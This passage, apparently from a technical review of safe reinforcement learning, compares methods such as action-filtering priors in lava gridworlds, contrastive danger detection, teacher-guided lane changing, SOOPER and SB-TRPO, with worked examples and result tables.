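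An agent that hardly moves will rarely step into lava, whether or not its prior contains any information about lava. Suppose two agents both enter lava on one in 20 forward moves. One makes 5 forward moves per episode, and the other would make 100 if it did not fall in. The first falls in during 23% of its episodes and the second during 99%, so the first appears much safer even though both have the same knowledge of the hazard.

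The low violation count in Doan and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence that the prior recognised lava. Violations per forward move, or per step spent facing lava, would be a better measure. Three seeds are also few for comparing violation counts. The zero return is more convincing, because the mean rule and the three MiniGrid actions are enough to explain it.

### Two more possible causes

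Doan and colleagues do not examine two features of their source tasks that may have made the prior worse.

One is that lava carried no penalty, so an accurate $Q_P$ would assign it the same values as open floor, and the differences in its output would be mostly errors. The mean rule would then prohibit actions because of these errors.

A penalty of 1 for lava would help near the lava but not elsewhere. If "forward" leads into lava and has a value of -1, and both turns have values close to 0, the mean is about -0.33. The filter then rejects only "forward", even if the values of the turns are slightly wrong. In the middle of the floor, all three values would still be close to 0, and the filter would still reject one or two actions at random. Even a good prior would therefore need a tolerance or a fixed cutoff to let the agent cross open floor.

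The other feature is that two of the four source maps had no lava. A network trained only on maps with walls has no data about stepping into lava, so its value estimate for that action is unreliable. These estimates still enter the average used to train $Q_P$. All four maps also have the same kind of task, reaching the far corner, so they provide little of the variety in goals that helps distinguish a hazard from a detour.

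An experiment with four lava maps and an explicit penalty could show how much of the failure comes from the prior and how much from the mean rule.

### Filtering only near danger

Doan and colleagues keep the prior but restrict where the agent uses it. Their agent checks whether its current state resembles a known unsafe state, and applies the filter only if it does. In other states, it explores epsilon-greedily.

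To measure resemblance for this check, the method learns a compact description of each image, in which distance reflects danger. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would not work well, because an image of an agent facing lava differs only slightly from one of the same agent one cell further back.

It begins with an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks: an encoder that compresses the image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder that reconstructs an approximation of the image from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so the code has to retain the important features of the scene. But an autoencoder only learns what a state looks like, so two states that look alike tend to have similar codes, even if one is safe and the other is not.

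A contrastive loss corrects this by separating the codes of safe and unsafe states. In one common form of such a loss, two states with codes $z_1$ and $z_2$ at a distance of $d = \lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert$ contribute:

$$L = \begin{cases} d^2 & \text{if both are safe or both are unsafe} \\ \max(0,\; m-d)^2 & \text{if one is safe and the other is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

The margin *m* sets how far apart safe and unsafe states should be. With a margin of 1, a safe and an unsafe state at a distance of 0.2 add 0.64 to the loss. Training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 1 and the pair no longer adds to the loss.

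The agent also keeps a separate memory of unsafe states. During training on the target task, it encodes its current state and measures the distance to the encodings of the stored states. If the distance is small, it treats the current state as dangerous and uses $Q_P$ to filter the action.

This gives the agent much more freedom. In the earlier example of 300 random steps, suppose a fifth are near lava, where the filter always rejects "forward". The agent now makes about 81 forward moves instead of 5.

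### More reward, and more violations

The repaired agent earned more reward than the agent with the original prior, but it also had more violations. One would expect both results from filtering in fewer places.

The repaired agent spends more time near lava because it moves around. It is also less protected there, because the filter now rejects a dangerous action only if the distance check recognises the state and $Q_P$ flags the action. Suppose each check succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the other. With ρ at 0.95, the original filter rejects 85.5% of dangerous proposals and the repaired one rejects 77%. The share that gets through rises from 14.5% to 23%, a factor of about 1.6, before counting the additional time near lava.

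The repair also keeps the old filter in use at the hardest part of the maze. A crossing point has lava beside it, so a working distance check will often switch the filter on there. If $Q_P$ wrongly rejects the step through the gap, the agent takes that step only about once in every 60 random steps it spends facing the gap. The repaired agent did earn reward, so it must have got through at least sometimes.

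### The price of the repair

Unlike Karimpanal and colleagues' method, the repair needs labelled hazards, because both the contrastive loss and the memory require examples of unsafe states. These labels are easy to obtain in the lava mazes. An episode that ends early without a reward must have ended in lava, so a program can label the failure automatically. But some agent has to step into lava to produce the first examples, and on a real robot the sign of failure may be less obvious.

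The prior's benefit is less clear once labels exist. Turning never takes a MiniGrid agent into lava, so an agent that reliably recognised when it was facing lava could stay safe by not moving forward, and it would not need to consult $Q_P$. The labels would also be enough to train a safety critic like the one in SQRL, which would rate actions as well as states.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* describes a method that rates actions with a classifier, which is trained on contrasting samples to predict the probability that a state-action pair will lead to an unsafe state. The agent uses these predictions to avoid risky paths while exploring and to change the objective it optimises. The paper reports tests on simulated robots.

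One could also give the agent information about danger instead of restricting its actions. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* notes that heavy penalties for early violations can stop an agent from exploring risky areas that may hold high rewards, which can leave it stuck with a poor solution. The paper proposes learning a description of how safe each state is and adding it to the agent's input. The policy can then learn to behave differently near a hazard without avoiding the whole area.

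### Random exploration only in safe states

Another method also filters by state but replaces the prior with a fixed safe behaviour. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, train a classifier to recognise states where free exploration is risky. A hand-written policy takes over in those states, and the agent explores as usual in all others.

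The classifier learns in a practice environment where collisions do no harm. Entezami and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid with a goal and an obstacle that moved up and down. The agent practised for 4,000 episodes, acting at random 60% of the time. They then labelled the states from which it had collided with the obstacle within two steps. Acting at random this often would make a safety critic overestimate the danger, but it suits this classifier, which has to predict where *random* actions are dangerous.

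The best classifier, a support vector machine, classified 92% of states correctly. It used only the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them, so it could work on maps it had never seen. The hand-written policy waited when the obstacle was approaching, or left its path by the shortest route.

The test used three new maps of 15 by 15 cells, each with a moving obstacle and five blocked cells. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, -1 for a collision and 0 for running out of time. The table shows averages over 2,000 training episodes and 20 runs, first for plain epsilon-greedy exploration and then for the new method. Episodes that ended in neither a collision nor a success were time-outs.

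| Algorithm and map | Collisions | Successes | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, map 1 | 28.7% → 6.2% | 67.9% → 86.0% | 3.4% → 7.8% |
| Q-learning, map 2 | 14.8% → 3.2% | 84.9% → 96.5% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Q-learning, map 3 | 12.9% → 4.8% | 87.0% → 95.0% | 0.1% → 0.2% |
| Sarsa, map 1 | 17.0% → 1.1% | 77.2% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 9.7% |
| Sarsa, map 2 | 10.1% → 0.9% | 89.5% → 98.7% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
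| Sarsa, map 3 | 9.2% → 2.7% | 90.6% → 97.2% | 0.2% → 0.1% |

Collisions fell by 63% to 94%, and the agent reached the goal more often on every map. The rewards were sparse here too, so a sparse reward alone doesn't make safe exploration fail. On the first map, the agent timed out more often, which is a mild form of the problem in the lava mazes, but the drop in collisions was larger than the rise in time-outs.

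The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because only the hand-written policy could stand still. The agent with plain exploration had to turn or move on every step. The new method still allowed many accidents, with 124 collisions in 2,000 episodes (6.2%).

Entezami and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can make mistakes and that a good safe policy may be hard to write for other tasks. Waiting, for example, is a sensible response to an obstacle on a fixed track but would be a poor one for a car on a motorway.

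### Guidance that fades as the agent becomes safer

A cautious driving policy may be easier to learn than to write. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SRATRL, a method in which a teacher policy helps a new student policy learn to change lanes. The amount of help depends on how safe the student currently is.

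Like the guide of Yang and colleagues, the teacher learned with a reward for distance covered and none for the eventual task. It learned in a simpler highway environment. It also takes over from the student for the rest of an episode, but it can do so before a crash. It takes over once a safety cost exceeds a threshold, and this cost rises when the car gets too close to others. At 20 metres per second, for example, the safe gap is 24 metres, and a gap of 18 metres has a cost of 0.25.

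The threshold τ changes after each training epoch, according to how often the teacher has recently been in control:

$$\tau \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\tau + \kappa\,(r^* - \hat r),\; 0,\; \tau_{\max}\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the recent share of steps under the teacher's control, $r^*$ is the reference share, and κ is 0.5. The threshold rises when the teacher's share is below the reference, giving the student more freedom, and falls when it is above, so the teacher takes over even sooner. Lowering the threshold makes sense while the student is dangerous, but it could also keep the student under the teacher's control if the cost function overestimates the danger of harmless situations.

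As in Yang and colleagues' method, a term $\beta \log \pi_T(a \mid s)$ in the student's learning target favours actions the teacher is likely to take. Here the weight β is the multiplier from the student's own safety constraint, so the guidance weakens as the student becomes safer. If the teacher gives an action a probability of 1%, the term subtracts 2.3 from the target at a β of 0.5 but only 0.05 at a β of 0.01. The method also gives less weight to the teacher's actions in training if the student would be much less likely than the teacher to take them.

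In medium traffic, the teacher alone crashed in 1% of test episodes but earned an average reward of only 30.4. The untrained student crashed in 75% and earned 16.3. After training, the student matched the teacher's 1% crash rate and earned 47.3, so the early restrictions did not permanently limit its performance.

A variant with a fixed rule for intervention had a worse crash rate and a lower speed. In medium traffic, its final crash rate was 6%, and its average speed was 19.3 metres per second, compared with 21.8 for the version that adjusted the restriction during training. This suggests that adjusting the restriction can work better than choosing a single level, though the result comes from one driving simulator.

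Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the return during training can differ from the teacher's, but they do not claim that the safety constraint will hold. The limit is also too loose to be useful for most of training. With their discount factor of 0.99 and five actions, it is smaller than the largest possible difference in returns only if interventions cover more than 99.4% of the disagreement between teacher and student.

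### A restriction that loosens with knowledge

Wendl and colleagues, whose method is called SOOPER, offer the strongest guarantee among these approaches. Before each action, their agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the cautious policy it started with. It takes the action only if the total is below the limit *d*:

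$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The agent may take an action if the cost already incurred plus the estimated future cost, discounted to the start of the episode, is within the limit. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action. Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. It may take an action if the discounted estimate is 3, but not if it is 5.

The estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty for uncertainty, which is large where the predictions of the agent's learned model are unreliable. As the agent collects data, the uncertainty shrinks and the estimate falls. An action's estimated cost may fall from 5 to 3, for example, making the action available. In the original lava experiment, by contrast, a false positive in the prior would remain until something corrected $Q_P$.

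The agent also has an incentive to expand what it can safely do. It trains inside its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there, so it learns to stay within the safety limit on its own when that earns more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to collect data that loosens the restriction further.

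In a lava maze, turning on the spot forever would count as a cautious policy, since it never causes a violation. The original filter left the agent close to this behaviour. In principle, a method like SOOPER would use such a policy only as a starting point, though the published version works with continuous states and actions.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. They also prove that, if the dynamics are not too difficult to learn, the average shortfall in reward per episode approaches zero as the number of episodes grows. The proofs assume that the cautious policy is safe, that the environment changes smoothly with the agent's state and actions, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct. Because the guarantee covers only the expected total cost, it would permit an occasional accident if the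 limit is above zero.

In simulation, SOOPER satisfied the constraint on all five tasks where the cautious policy came from an environment with different dynamics. It performed at least as well as any other method that also satisfied the constraint.

### Measuring the trade-off

Two agents that differ in both return and number of violations are hard to rank. Varying how strongly a method favours safety is more informative, because it shows how much reward the agent loses for each gain in safety. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) did this in *SB-TRPO* for the policies their algorithm learned.

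At each small policy update, SB-TRPO computes the largest reduction in safety cost that a step of that size could achieve, but requires only a fixed fraction of it, called the safety bias. The rest of the step can go towards increasing reward. A safety bias of 1 prioritizes the largest possible cost reduction, as CPO does when its policy violates the constraint.

Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show how this priority can make an agent too cautious. From a starting state, only action *a* leads to a second state. There, *a* risks a violation, while action *b* is safe and earns a reward. The best policy is to enter the second state and then choose *b*. But a policy that still sometimes chooses *a* in the second state can reduce its risk fastest by not entering that state. CPO therefore never becomes more likely to enter than it was initially, even though the second state is safe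 for an agent that chooses *b* there. The same problem arises when an agent must pass through a gap between two pools of lava.

An idealised version of SB-TRPO avoids this problem when its safety bias is below 1. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, this version converges to the lowest possible cost and to the highest reward among policies with that cost. The practical algorithm approximates it and has only weaker, local guarantees.

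They measured safety by the share of episodes without a single violation. They also reported the "safe reward", an average in which every episode with a violation counts as 0. These are the results for Safety Gymnasium's harder goal task with the Point robot, where the constrained methods all aimed for zero cost:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 |
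| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | 86% | -1.3 |

CPO was the safest of these four, but its robot on average moved away from the goal, so it earned less reward than it would have by doing nothing. FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, earned the most reward but had a violation in two thirds of its episodes.

When Wagner and colleagues varied the safety bias between 0.6 and 0.9, the results lay close to a straight line along which reward fell as safety rose. The other algorithms mostly fell below this line or earned a negative reward. A user can therefore choose a point on the line according to how harmful a violation would be.

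The distance threshold in Doan and colleagues' repair could be adjusted in a similar way. At a threshold of zero, the filter almost never applies, so the agent behaves like an ordinary DQN. The filter applies everywhere if the threshold is very large, as in the original method. Running the agent at several thresholds would show whether any of them gives most of the reward with few of the violations.

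However, the line for SB-TRPO describes the trained policies, not the accidents during training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting, and they exclude safe exploration from their scope. Their measures would still suit the lava mazes, because an agent that turns in circles would have no violations but its safe reward of 0 would make its failure obvious.

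### From grids to hardware

Karimpanal et al. and Doan et al. tested their priors only in grids and simulators. Researchers have tested related methods beyond these settings, but mostly with failure records or cautious policies instead of Q-functions from ordinary tasks.

| Work | Knowledge from earlier experience | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Karimpanal and colleagues | Q-functions of three source tasks | Simulated robot among 12 hazards, three trials |
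| Doan and colleagues | Q-functions from four mazes, plus labelled unsafe states | Three lava mazes, three seeds |
| Entezami and colleagues | Classifier of risky states | Three grids, 20 runs each |
| Huang and colleagues | Teacher policy | Highway simulator with replayed real traffic |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Critic trained on recorded violations | Physical robot avoiding obstacles with camera images |
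| Wendl and colleagues | Cautious policy | Physical remote-controlled race car, five seeds |

Huang and colleagues tested their trained policy in more realistic traffic by replaying the recorded movements of vehicles on US Highway 101 in their simulator. The policy crashed in 9% of episodes, compared with 1 to 2% in ordinary simulated traffic. The 9% rate was still the lowest among the methods they compared, with PPO-Lagrangian at 15%. Part of the increase may come from the replay itself, because the recorded vehicles cannot brake for the policy's car.

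Wendl and colleagues trained their agent on a real race car. The car received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Delays in the controls and the motion-tracking system made this harder. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. During training on the real car, the average cost stayed within the limit, and the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the cautious one.

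This is good evidence that a robot can improve on a restrictive starting policy while keeping its safety limit, but it doesn't show that a prior extracted from old Q-functions would allow the same improvement. The race car began with a policy that already drove acceptably and a model that could estimate its own uncertainty, whereas $Q_P$ only ranks the actions in each state, without indicating how reliable the ranking is.
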